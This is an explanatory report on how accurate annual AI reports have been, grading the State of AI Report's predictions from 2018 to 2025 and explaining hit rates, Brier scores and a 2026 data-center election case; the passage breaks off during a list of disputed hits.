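# How accurate are annual AI progress reports? The record of their predictions and trend claims

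## What do annual AI reports claim, and how is a claim scored?

Annual AI reports describe what the newest AI systems can do, how much money and computing power companies put into them, how many people use them, and how governments respond. Policymakers, journalists and investors often quote these reports because few other documents cover so much. Some reports also predict what will happen over the following year. Others only describe, but readers who see a steep upward trend on a chart tend to extend it past the last data point, and so use the description as a forecast too.

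Checking these claims against events takes some care because many have no date, very few include a probability, and the people who make them often have money or a cause at stake.

### Who publishes the reports, and who pays?

The main report with explicit predictions is Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, a free slide deck on research, industry, politics and safety that has come out every year since 2018. It closes with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months. Nathan Benaich, the firm's founder, writes it; Ian Hogarth was co-author until 2022. The firm produces the report itself and states that no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. But Air Street Capital is a venture capital firm that invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in young AI companies, and it gains when such companies rise in value. Benaich is open about this. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, a post announcing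 the latest edition, Benaich (2026) argued that robotics is nearing its "GPT-2 moment", a reference to the 2019 language model that came shortly before the field took off, and in the next sentence named four companies in the firm's portfolio as evidence.

The AI Index first came out in 2017, and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now publishes it. The Index collects data on subjects including research output, test scores, investment, laws and public opinion, but has no yearly list of graded predictions. On its *AI Index* web page, HAI promises "unbiased, rigorously vetted, and globally sourced data" and says that it relies on philanthropic support. An outside summary, Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, names the 2026 edition's supporting partners as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the data company Quid and the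 IT firm Infosys. The only sum that is easy to find is a $78,000 grant from September 2021, which Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index* records under a programme on risks from advanced AI.

The steering committee also has ties to industry. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), most members work at universities, but they also include Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and people from Google, Salesforce and AI21 Labs. Google and OpenAI help fund the Index, which ranks their models, although Stanford HAI calls it independent.

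The Index grew out of an older Stanford project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). AI100 traces its origin to a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI, whose questions proved too large for a single study. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, then proposed a century-long programme. He and his wife Mary committed to funding it, according to Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015). *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) dates the project's start to December 2014 and its first report to September 2016. A new panel of researchers returns to the same standing questions every five years, so AI100 is not an annual report. It belongs in the comparison because each panel records what experts think AI can and cannot do, and the next panel has to review that record.

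Analyst firms, which sell research and data to businesses and investors, publish outlooks every autumn and winter. Clients pay for next year's outlook but seldom for a grading of last year's. Forrester's *Three Questions That Will Define AI In 2026* draws on a survey of more than 1,400 people who make decisions about AI in their companies. Forrester notes that these companies already use AI and are therefore ahead of the average firm. The results may not represent business in general. Other outlooks are harder to obtain. Lux Research's *AI in 2026* is a webinar, and the firm sends the slides to those who registered.

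Surveys of forecasters are the newest kind of these publications. AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, ran one about 2025 with the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and expects it to be fast. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. The organisers ran it again a year later as *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (AI Futures Project).

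AI Digest belongs to Sage, a US charity. Open Philanthropy paid Sage $7,275 for work on the 2025 questions, according to Good Ventures' *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions*, and Open Philanthropy's *Sage AI Explainers* records $550,000 for AI Digest's public explainers. Open Philanthropy has also given about $10 million to the Forecasting Research Institute, which also studies how well people forecast, according to its *Sage Software Tools for Forecasting*.

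Any bias in the survey comes less from financial interest than from the respondents' shared outlook. AI Digest recruited them mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI's analysis of the results, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, reports that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Because the respondents expected fast progress, their median answer does not represent what experts at large believed.

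### What kinds of claim do the reports make?

A prediction says that an event will happen, or a threshold will be reached, by a certain date. In 2023 Benaich predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within the year. A year later the State of AI Report team graded this a miss, adding that spending passed that threshold soon afterwards. The grade is still a miss because the deadline was part of the prediction.

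A trend claim describes the direction or speed of a measured series. For example, Stanford HAI reports that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. This describes past growth, but a reader who extends it for three more years would expect roughly 36 times as much computing power (3.3 × 3.3 × 3.3). Stanford HAI did not publish that figure. Checking the claim as a forecast means measuring the same series in the same way and seeing whether the rate held.

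Extending a trend is a reasonable way to forecast. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) cites research in which a simple exponential curve fits the progress of many different technologies surprisingly well, but warns that finding the right thing to measure is not always easy. A trend claim can therefore mislead readers in two ways. The trend may change, or it may continue but stop tracking what people care about.

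Some trend claims have no data series behind them. The first takeaway of the 2026 AI Index opens with "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating." The evidence given for this includes a large one-year gain on a coding test, but showing acceleration requires comparing gains over at least two intervals.

Reports also state what AI cannot yet do. The 2026 Index says that the best model read analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time and that robots succeeded in 12% of household tasks. Both are measurements that were true or false when they were made, and neither includes a date by which the result might change. Readers still take them as forecasts, partly because of the wording. Stanford HAI adds that the robot figure shows "how far AI is from mastering the physical world", and "far" is easy to read as "a long time". The AI100 project similarly described general intelligence, meaning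 AI not built for one particular job, as "much further from realization" than the specialised systems of its first report.

Nobody can grade such a statement as a hit or a miss, but one can repeat the test each year and record how long the limit lasted. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarizes the third AI100 panel's November 2026 report. In this summary, the panel lists creative work, mathematics and software development as fields that AI is already transforming, though they were "believed to be beyond its reach", and concludes that few people had predicted where AI would be even five years earlier.

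Most claims about AI ability are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. AI scores are compared with the human baseline, the score that people reached on the same benchmark. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates models. Benaich observes that tests meant to last for years now approach saturation within months.

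A score measured against a human baseline can mean something quite different from a raw score. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from the evaluation group METR, assigns 0 to the performance of the starting code and 1 to the level human experts reached, so 1.13 is somewhat better than the experts. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Stanford HAI writes that AI went from 60% to "near 100%" of the human baseline in one year. Epoch AI put the best result at the end of 2025 at 80.9% of the problems, so "near 100%" is easy to misread as a nearly perfect score.

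### How does a grader decide whether a prediction came true?

To score a prediction, a grader needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. They specify which source counts, which version of a test to use, and what to do if the thing in question ceases to exist. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) write in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a forecasting target commonly has to be well specified and open to unambiguous evaluation to have any value. Many analyst claims don't meet this standard. PitchBook's *2026 Artificial Intelligence Outlook* lists traditional analytics software among the industries "most at risk" from AI, but gives no way to measure whether that risk has materialized. Graders would have to invent their own tests, which might well differ.

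A claim can be hard to score even with good criteria. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were as persuaders, but OpenAI dropped that category from its safety framework in April 2025, so the question was never resolved. The RE-Bench result came from a run on only five of the seven tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

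A prediction without a deadline can be hard to score. In October 2020, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that "NVIDIA does not end up completing its acquisition of Arm." The State of AI Report's public scorecard lists this as a hit, with a note that the companies gave up the deal in February 2022, sixteen months after the prediction. If the prediction covered only the next twelve months, it was modest, because large mergers under regulatory review often take longer than that. Predicting that the deal would never close was bold, and a check after twelve months could not have settled it.

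The State of AI Report uses three grades. A hit is a prediction that came true. A partial was right in direction but failed a condition: the right event at the wrong size, say, or the right trend through the wrong company. A miss did not come true. Two rates follow from them:

- Strict hit rate = hits ÷ all graded predictions
- Half-credit rate = (hits + ½ × partials) ÷ all graded predictions

The predictions in Benaich's report have so far produced 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a success rate of 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partials get half credit. When the scorecard covered 59 predictions, it displayed 66% "with partial credit", but it counted every partial as a full hit. Half credit would have given 59%. Benaich's team grades the predictions itself and advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

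Partial scores are most common with compound predictions, which join several conditions that must all hold. If a forecaster gives each of three independent conditions an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The chance is higher if the conditions tend to come true together, but it can never exceed that of the least likely condition. Detail makes a prediction sound well informed, but each added condition is another way for it to be wrong. Half credit partly offsets this, and whether it should is a matter of taste.

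### Why is a hit rate not enough?

Two forecasters who always state the right probability can have very different hit rates. If one makes ten predictions that each have a 90% chance of coming true, and the other makes ten that each have a 20% chance, the first will get nine right on average and the second two. They are equally good at forecasting and differ only in the questions they chose. Someone who sees only the hit rates can't tell this, and the State of AI Report, which attaches no probabilities to its predictions, gives its readers only hit rates.

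Luck also makes scores hard to interpret when there are few predictions. A forecaster who makes ten predictions a year, each with an even chance of coming true, will get between three and seven right in about nine years out of ten. A fall from 60% one year to 40% the next may therefore be due to chance.

One remedy is to compare the record with a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind happen. The State of AI Report team defends its record on these grounds, arguing that most of its predictions concern unusual events and that someone who always predicted against such events "would score well and say nothing". The argument is sound, but applying it requires a base rate for each prediction. A 48% hit rate is excellent if such events happen one time in ten and poor if they happen six times in ten. Forecasting researchers have deliberately set up comparisons of this kind. *Some historical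 evaluations of forecasting* reports that Philip Tetlock's study of political experts compared their forecasts with those of basic computer algorithms.

The other remedy is to ask forecasters for probabilities and check their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. But a well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Someone who knows that a tenth of all proposed mergers collapse, and answers 10% for every merger, will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone tell which mergers are more likely to collapse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on testing language models as forecasters, warns that calibration can even penalise useful forecasting.

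The Brier score goes further. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the stated probability, and o is the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. For example, the AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models in several areas. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

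(0.60 − 1)² = 0.16; (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49; (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225

(0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

If any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", the median forecast was right on two of the three questions. Its Brier score was slightly worse than a forecast of 50% on every question would have earned, because the wrong forecast was fairly far off and the two right ones were not much more certain than 50%. Three questions about a single company's paperwork are too few to judge any forecaster, but the same calculations apply to larger sets of questions.

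If an event's true probability is q and a forecaster gives it probability p, the expected Brier score on that question is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term measures the forecaster's error. The first depends only on the question, so it remains even when the forecast is perfect. The two ideal forecasters above have an error term of zero, but the one with the 90% questions has an expected score of 0.09 and the one with the 20% questions has 0.16. The Brier score therefore doesn't make different sets of questions comparable either, though it is a fair way to compare people who answered the same ones.

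Contest results support this. *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, includes a regular competitor's table of Brier scores from a run of forecasting contests, with scores from 0.12 to 0.28. A score of 0.14 took second place among 838 entrants in one contest, while a nominally better 0.12 came 39th of 2,983 in another. A 0.23, close to the 0.25 that forecasting 50% on every question would get, placed 17th of 378.

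The formula also explains a complaint that forecasters often make about rare events. Someone who says 1% when the truth is 5% is wrong by a factor of five, but the error adds only 0.0016 to their expected penalty, which barely changes their average. In *Automated Oracle*, the forecasting writer accelxr similarly objects that skill in judging 1% risks improves a score less than a slight edge on even-odds questions. This does no harm for most yearly claims about benchmarks and revenue, but it would be a serious defect for claims about disasters.

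### Do short, quantified forecasts do better?

Research on older technology forecasts suggests that accuracy depends on the forecasting method and the time horizon. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of past forecasts, and only these two had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Brundage reports the same two findings, citing a 2012 study by Carie Mullins, who also co-authored the 2013 paper, so the two studies count as one line of evidence.

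Chess is the standard example of a successful AI forecast. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would defeat the human champion in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an exception. They suspect that most earlier AI forecasts did badly because forecasters were asking when machines would reach human-level intelligence, for which no rating scale exists. Forecasts are less likely to go wrong when they extend a measured trend over a short period. Short forecasts must also do better partly because their questions are easier, since most things change little in most years.

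Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. A report that checks experts' predictions after twelve months is therefore testing them on timing, which they predict less well.

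## How often has the State of AI Report been right?

By the State of AI Report's own grading, 33 of the 69 graded predictions from its 2018 to 2025 editions were hits, a little under half. Its public scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*, gives each prediction's wording and grade with a one-line reason, so readers can see what sort of prediction failed. An outside grader might grade some predictions differently.

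### How much do the results vary from year to year?

| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
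| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The State of AI Report team publishes the counts and the half-credit rates, and the strict rates are calculated from the counts. The strict rate ranges from 20% to 67% across years, but much of that spread may be luck. If every prediction had the same chance of coming true, a record of 33 hits in 69 would be compatible with any chance between about 36% and 59% (95% Wilson confidence interval). The intervals for single years are far wider, from 30% to 90% for 2019, the best year, and from 6% to 51% for 2025, the worst. Because those two intervals overlap, the table isn't enough to establish that the team's forecasting got worse. The calculation also treats the predictions as independent, but at least four involve NVIDIA, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

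The 2025 set still looks weak. If each prediction had a 53% chance of being right, the strict rate for the seven earlier editions, a set of ten would get two or fewer hits only about 4% of the time. But 2025 stands out because it is the worst of eight years, and the chance that at least one of eight such sets would score 20% or lower is about one in four.

The wording of the 2025 predictions explains more than bad luck does. Four of the five partials went to compound predictions that came only partly true:

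- President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, but the Supreme Court did not strike it down.
- The AI-made short film *Thanksgiving Day* won a public vote and then lost a cinema release after a backlash, but the team could not establish that audiences at large admired it.
- The UN Security Council took up AI risks in September 2026, but the team found no cyberattack that had forced an emergency debate.
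- Opposition to data centers became a national campaign issue, but nobody yet knew whether it would affect the November elections, because Benaich published the 2026 edition on October 8, 26 days before the vote.

The 2019 predictions, which scored best, may have benefited from extra time. According to Air Street Capital, that edition came out on June 28, 2019 and the next one on October 1, 2020, so the predictions had about fifteen months to come true instead of twelve.

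### Are some topics easier for the team than others?

The team has also sorted its predictions from 2018 to 2024 by topic. The last column of this table adds the 2025 set, using the topic labels on the scorecard.

| Topic | Graded, 2018–2024 | Hits | Partials | Misses | Half-credit rate | Same rate with 2025 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 68% |
| Policy | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 64% |
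| Bio | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Safety | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 63% |
| Media | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| Research | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% | 64% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% | 43% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% | 38% |

The rows add up to 57 predictions, not 59, because the published table omits a hit about universities setting up undergraduate degrees in AI (labeled Talent in the scorecard) and a miss about the spread of JAX, a programming framework for machine learning (labeled Tools).

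The team concludes from these figures that it predicts technology and the people who build it better than it predicts dealmakers and governments. That may be true, but there are too few predictions to establish it. Five of the nine topics contain only three or four predictions, and changing one grade in a group of three moves the rate by up to 33 percentage points. Even for industry (7 hits in 10) and hardware (3 in 8), chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five. Policy, which is largely about governments, also scored slightly higher than research.

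Each topic's success rate also depends on how the predictions are labelled. The failed prediction about investment in humanoid robots is labelled as industry. Moving it to investment would lower that topic's rate from 38% to 30%. But industry also includes a successful prediction that start-ups working on language technology would raise more than $100 million, and moving both would bring the rate for investment to 42%. The two other money-related failures that the team discusses most, on the value of the chip-equipment maker ASML and on chips in the US–China trade war, are both labelled as hardware.

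### Which predictions came true?

Three of the hits appear in Benaich's announcement of the 2026 edition as examples of past successes, and they succeeded in quite different ways.

In 2020 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that attention-based networks, also called transformers, would spread from language processing to computer vision and reach the best results there. Transformers learn how strongly each part of the input bears on every other part. They already dominated language processing, but most image-recognition systems used convolutional networks, which process small neighbouring patches of a picture and combine the results layer by layer. Google researchers then published the Vision Transformer, which used no convolutional network and could match or beat the leading ones at classifying images. When the team graded the prediction a year later, vision transformers held first place on ImageNet,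 a standard image-recognition benchmark. In the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, the team describes this as probably its best prediction, judged by its consequences, and adds that it came before Google's publication. With no trend in vision to extend, the prediction required a judgement about where the method would work next.

The prediction that NVIDIA would fail to buy Arm, a British company that licenses chip designs to much of the industry, was about what regulators would do. The team graded it correct in 2021 because the deal had not closed in time and was still under investigation. At that point the deal had only been delayed. NVIDIA and Arm's owner, SoftBank, abandoned it the following February, citing regulatory obstacles.

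The third prediction, which Benaich made in October 2024, was that an open model, one that anybody can download and run, would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks. Released the month before, o1 worked through a problem at length before answering and scored well above earlier models on reasoning tests. About three months after the prediction, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and reported that it scored higher than o1 on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and on SWE-bench Verified. The State of AI Report team considers this its most difficult success. The 2024 edition had already reported that open models were closing in on the leaders, but it was uncertain whether they could catch up with a new kind of model within a year.

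### Which predictions failed outright?

The team says its worst recent miss was about humanoid robots. In October 2024, Benaich predicted that investment in them would trail off because companies would struggle to find enough customers with a real use for the robots. Air Street Press, the firm's newsletter, drew a comparison with self-driving cars, noting that Waymo had needed fifteen years and more than $10 billion to get going and that Apple had abandoned its car project after spending $1 billion. It also argued that simpler robots built from off-the-shelf parts could already do most warehouse work cheaply.

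Investors put about $3 billion into humanoids in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024. Figure alone raised more than $1 billion of this at a valuation of $39 billion, fifteen times its valuation nineteen months earlier. The rest of the industry still raised about $2 billion, more than the entire 2024 total. The State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* says the team had merged two questions, whether the robots would sell and whether investors would keep funding the attempt. The doubts about sales may yet prove right, but the prediction was about funding, and the 2024 edition contained evidence against it. *A Year of Contending Forces*, a summary of that edition, says robotics already took almost 30% of venture investment.

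The second failed prediction was Benaich's 2024 claim that strong results from Apple's research would speed up the move to personal AI that runs on people's own devices. Apple had published credible work on small, efficient models and had two billion devices in use. On-device AI gained ground in 2025, but the State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* attributes this to small open models from other developers and new AI chips in consumer hardware. Apple postponed its rebuilt Siri assistant to 2026, and in January 2026 it agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a version of Google's Gemini model to run it. In June, the market research firm IDC (2026) reported that Apple was releasing the new Siri as a preview with a waiting list, even for developers testing the software.

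The team now believes that it mistook Apple's research output for the ability to ship a product. That diagnosis is useful because it explains why the prediction failed even though the evidence for it, Apple's papers, was accurate.

In 2021 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, would reach a market value of $500 billion within twelve months. A year later it was worth about $165 billion, a third of the target. The State of AI Report team writes that the company took years longer to approach $500 billion. The prediction depended on share prices as well as demand for chips, and a correct view of demand is little help in predicting share prices over a single year.

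### Which predictions were only early?

The State of AI Report team lists two other misses as right but premature. In June 2018 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded the prediction a miss in 2019. The team says it came true in 2022, by which time chips were central to American export controls. It arguably came true earlier, in May 2020, when the US Commerce Department restricted which chips foreign factories using American technology, including those of Taiwan's TSMC, could make for the Chinese company Huawei. That was about two years after publication and one year after the prediction's deadline.

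The prediction of a $1 billion training run is harder to date. In October 2024 the team counted it as a miss, explaining "Not quite yet" and suggesting another year. The team later said that events had overtaken the prediction, but gave no model, date or cost. The claim is plausible given how much AI companies now spend on computing, but they rarely publish the cost of a single training run, and without a named run nobody can tell how late the prediction was.

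The team's own account omits a third early prediction. In 2021 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that Anthropic, then a new company, would publish work on the level of the most famous AI results and so become a "third pole" of research on general AI. They graded this "Not yet" in 2022. In October 2026 Benaich described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Anthropic ahead on one of the two main rankings.

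If all three counted as hits, the strict rate would rise from 48% to 52%. The team is right to leave them as misses, because a prediction without a deadline becomes slightly more likely to have come true with each year that passes. A prediction that came true two years late was still useful to a reader who wants to know which way AI is heading, but it may not have been to an investor or legislator who had to act within the year.

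### Do the team's explanations fit its misses?

The State of AI Report team attributes its misses mainly to timing, saying it tended to get the direction right but the date wrong. It also says it underestimated "narrative gravity" in capital markets, meaning investors' willingness to fund a compelling story before the evidence arrives, and that it sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company. Chips, humanoids and Apple are good examples of these errors, but the full list of 23 misses supports some of the three explanations better than others.

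The best-supported explanation for the misses is that the predictions were too early. According to Benaich, the chip, training-run and Anthropic predictions came true later. ASML's value at least moved towards the target. The reasons given for eight of the 23 misses contain the word "yet", including those on self-improving AI agents, a hit video game built around generative AI, and lending funds backed by AI chips. But "yet" only implies that these things were still expected, and the scorecard does not record whether they later happened. Some misses also had the direction wrong. Funding for humanoid robots doubled when it was predicted to fall, and JAX's share of new code repositories stayed below 1% when it was predicted to grow from 1% to 5%.

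The explanation about capital markets does worse. Seven misses concern funding, deals or company values. If the team had underrated investors' enthusiasm, those predictions should mostly have been too pessimistic, but only two were: the one on humanoids, and one from 2022 that a prominent chip start-up would close or sell for less than half its last valuation. The other five expected more money or more deals than arrived in time:

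- more than $5 billion of American and Chinese takeovers of European machine-learning companies (2018)
- more than $100 million for Chinese and European defence start-ups (2020)
- a $500 billion ASML (2021)
- the purchase of at least one of five named chip start-ups by a large company (2021)
- funds that lend against AI chips in place of venture capital (2023)

Elsewhere on the same page, the team gives a better explanation for its weak scores in these topics, which is that it was too specific about transactions. That fits nearly all seven. It is also consistent with Fye and colleagues' finding, from older technology forecasts, that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

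The Apple prediction missed because it picked the wrong company, but that explains few of the other misses. Three others also named a single lab or company as the source of a research advance. The Anthropic prediction was early, and the team mentions no rival that did the work instead in its explanations of the Facebook and DeepMind misses. Predictions that name a company have not generally done badly, either. Four predicted that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, would make an advance, and three of them were right, on the game StarCraft, structural biology and the physical sciences.

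The three explanations account for seven misses on the evidence so far: four by timing, two by capital markets and one by the choice of company. If everything the team marked "yet" eventually happens, they will account for 13. The remaining ten include the prediction that a game generated by AI in real time would become the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch, where the top five in 2026 were all conventional games, and the prediction that countries unable to build their own AI would adopt "AI neutrality" as a foreign policy doctrine. For most of these ten, the simplest explanation is that the team predicted something unusual and it didn't happen, as one should expect from a forecaster who makes bold predictions.

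### Did opposition to data centers sway the 2026 elections?

In October 2025 Benaich predicted that "Datacenter NIMBYism" (from "not in my back yard", meaning local opposition to data centers) would take the United States by storm and sway certain midterm or gubernatorial elections in 2026. The team graded the prediction a partial before the vote, so the November results are the first real test of the claim about elections.

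The first half is now beyond serious dispute. The pollster Alex Lundry tracked 47 local ballot measures on data centers across ten states and reported that the side seeking restrictions won 46 of them, typically with about 77% of the vote (*Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). A narrower count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, found that it won 40 of 41. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

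It is much harder to tell whether the issue swayed elections, because that depends on how people would have voted without it. Exit polls are only indirect evidence. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice for Congress, but about 90% said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. When the polling firm TrueDot asked voters in late October for their single most important issue, only 3% named data centers. OpenAI, which builds data centers, paid for that poll.

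TrueDot also tested the question's wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. Lundry concludes that many people say an issue had some effect when the wording implies that it did. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, although even those voters may have backed the same candidate anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats. But most Republican voters also opposed having one nearby, and they still mainly voted Republican.

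Individual races offer better evidence. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after running advertisements that called the incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". The race would have been tied if one voter in forty had switched sides, so the issue could have decided it without mattering to most people. Republican strategists had reportedly worried about this possibility in an August memo. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that in South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews unseated a senator whom her advertisements called "Data Center Darline". *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) makes a similar case for a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's second congressional district.

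Georgia is perhaps the clearest case. In 2026, Democrats won a majority on the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates the largest electricity company and helps set power prices, after two decades of Republican control. *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026) describes data centers and power bills as central concerns for the state's voters. These issues were also a large part of the commission's work. Democrats had already unseated two commissioners in 2025 with more than 62% of the vote.

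Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of any one issue on these races. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favouring rapid AI adoption. That figure means little without the same share for Republicans who kept their seats, especially since congressional Republicans generally lean towards supporting data centers. In Texas, the new agriculture commissioner, Clayton Tucker, told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory, but winning candidates are not neutral judges of why they won. In the text of Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), four survey researchers suggest only that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses.

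The grade therefore depends on the standard of proof. Before the vote, the State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* said it would accept a campaign advertisement, debate, poll, candidate platform or post-election analysis showing that an AI infrastructure project had "materially shaped" a race. Ohio and Georgia very likely meet that test. But the prediction said "sways", and an advertisement shows that a campaign thought an issue would move votes, not that it did. A hit is defensible under the published test, though a strict reader could still keep the partial grade. Changing the grade to a hit would raise the 2025 set from two hits to three and the whole record from 48% to 49%.

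## Would an independent grader agree, and how hard were the predictions?

An independent grader would probably put the State of AI Report's strict hit rate a little below the team's own 48%. Of the 69 grades, 22 are open to dispute. Lowering only the generous ones gives a strict rate of 33%, raising only the harsh ones gives 58%, and doing both gives 43%.

The fairest standard is the State of AI Report team's own, under which a prediction that failed any of its conditions is at best a partial. A hit should therefore meet every condition in its published wording. Several predictions graded as hits should be partials by this standard, because they missed a condition according to the explanation the team printed beside the grade.

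### Which hits look too generous?

Two predictions that the State of AI Report team graded as hits fell short of the numbers they specified. In the 2021 edition, the team predicted that small models mixing transformers with convolutional networks would match the best ImageNet score, 90.88%, with a tenth of the record holder's 2.44 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). The team counted a hit because Google's MaxViT "almost matched" the record, but MaxViT scored 89.53% and had 475 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the record holder. In the 2022 edition, the team predicted that a leading language model would train on ten times as much data as DeepMind's Chinchilla, which learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The evidence was a report that GPT-4 used 13 trillion, or 9.3 times as much, and the team introduced that figure in the 2023 edition with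 "We don't know for sure". Both predictions came close and are partials by the team's definition.

The 2021 prediction about games fell further short. The team predicted that transformers would replace recurrent networks, an older design, in learning "world models" (internal simulations of an environment), and that agents using these models would surpass people in large and rich games. The team counted this as a hit because two systems, DeepMind's Gato and the University of Geneva's IRIS, "make progress in this direction". Gato had no world model and learned mostly by imitating recorded behaviour. IRIS had one, but it played simple Atari games and beat humans at only 10 of 26.

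The 2020 prediction of the first 10-trillion-parameter language model is harder to grade. The team counted it as a hit because Microsoft had demonstrated training for models of up to 32 trillion parameters. That demonstration tested software and memory. It showed that Microsoft's chips could run the training steps, but Microsoft did not produce a finished model of that size, so the team's published evidence supports only a partial. The hit may well be right, though, because Alibaba researchers reported in early October 2021, days before the grading, that they had trained a 10-trillion-parameter model, M6-10T. This is better evidence, but the team did not use it.

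For two other hits, the evidence is older than the prediction. In October 2023 Benaich predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024. Air Street Capital graded this a hit because it "had already happened last year" with "Heart on My Sleeve", an imitation of the singers Drake and The Weeknd. That song came out in April 2023, streaming services removed it within days, and it never reached the Hot 100's top ten. The team's other example reached number 27 on a German chart, which the prediction didn't name, so the prediction was a miss.

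In 2024 Benaich predicted that an app or website made by someone who could not code would go viral. The team's example is Formula Bot, a spreadsheet tool that drew 100,000 visitors overnight, but that happened in 2022. Another app may have qualified, since AI coding tools spread quickly in 2025. The team doesn't name one, so a strict grader would have to mark the prediction wrong.

Three more hits met only part of their wording:

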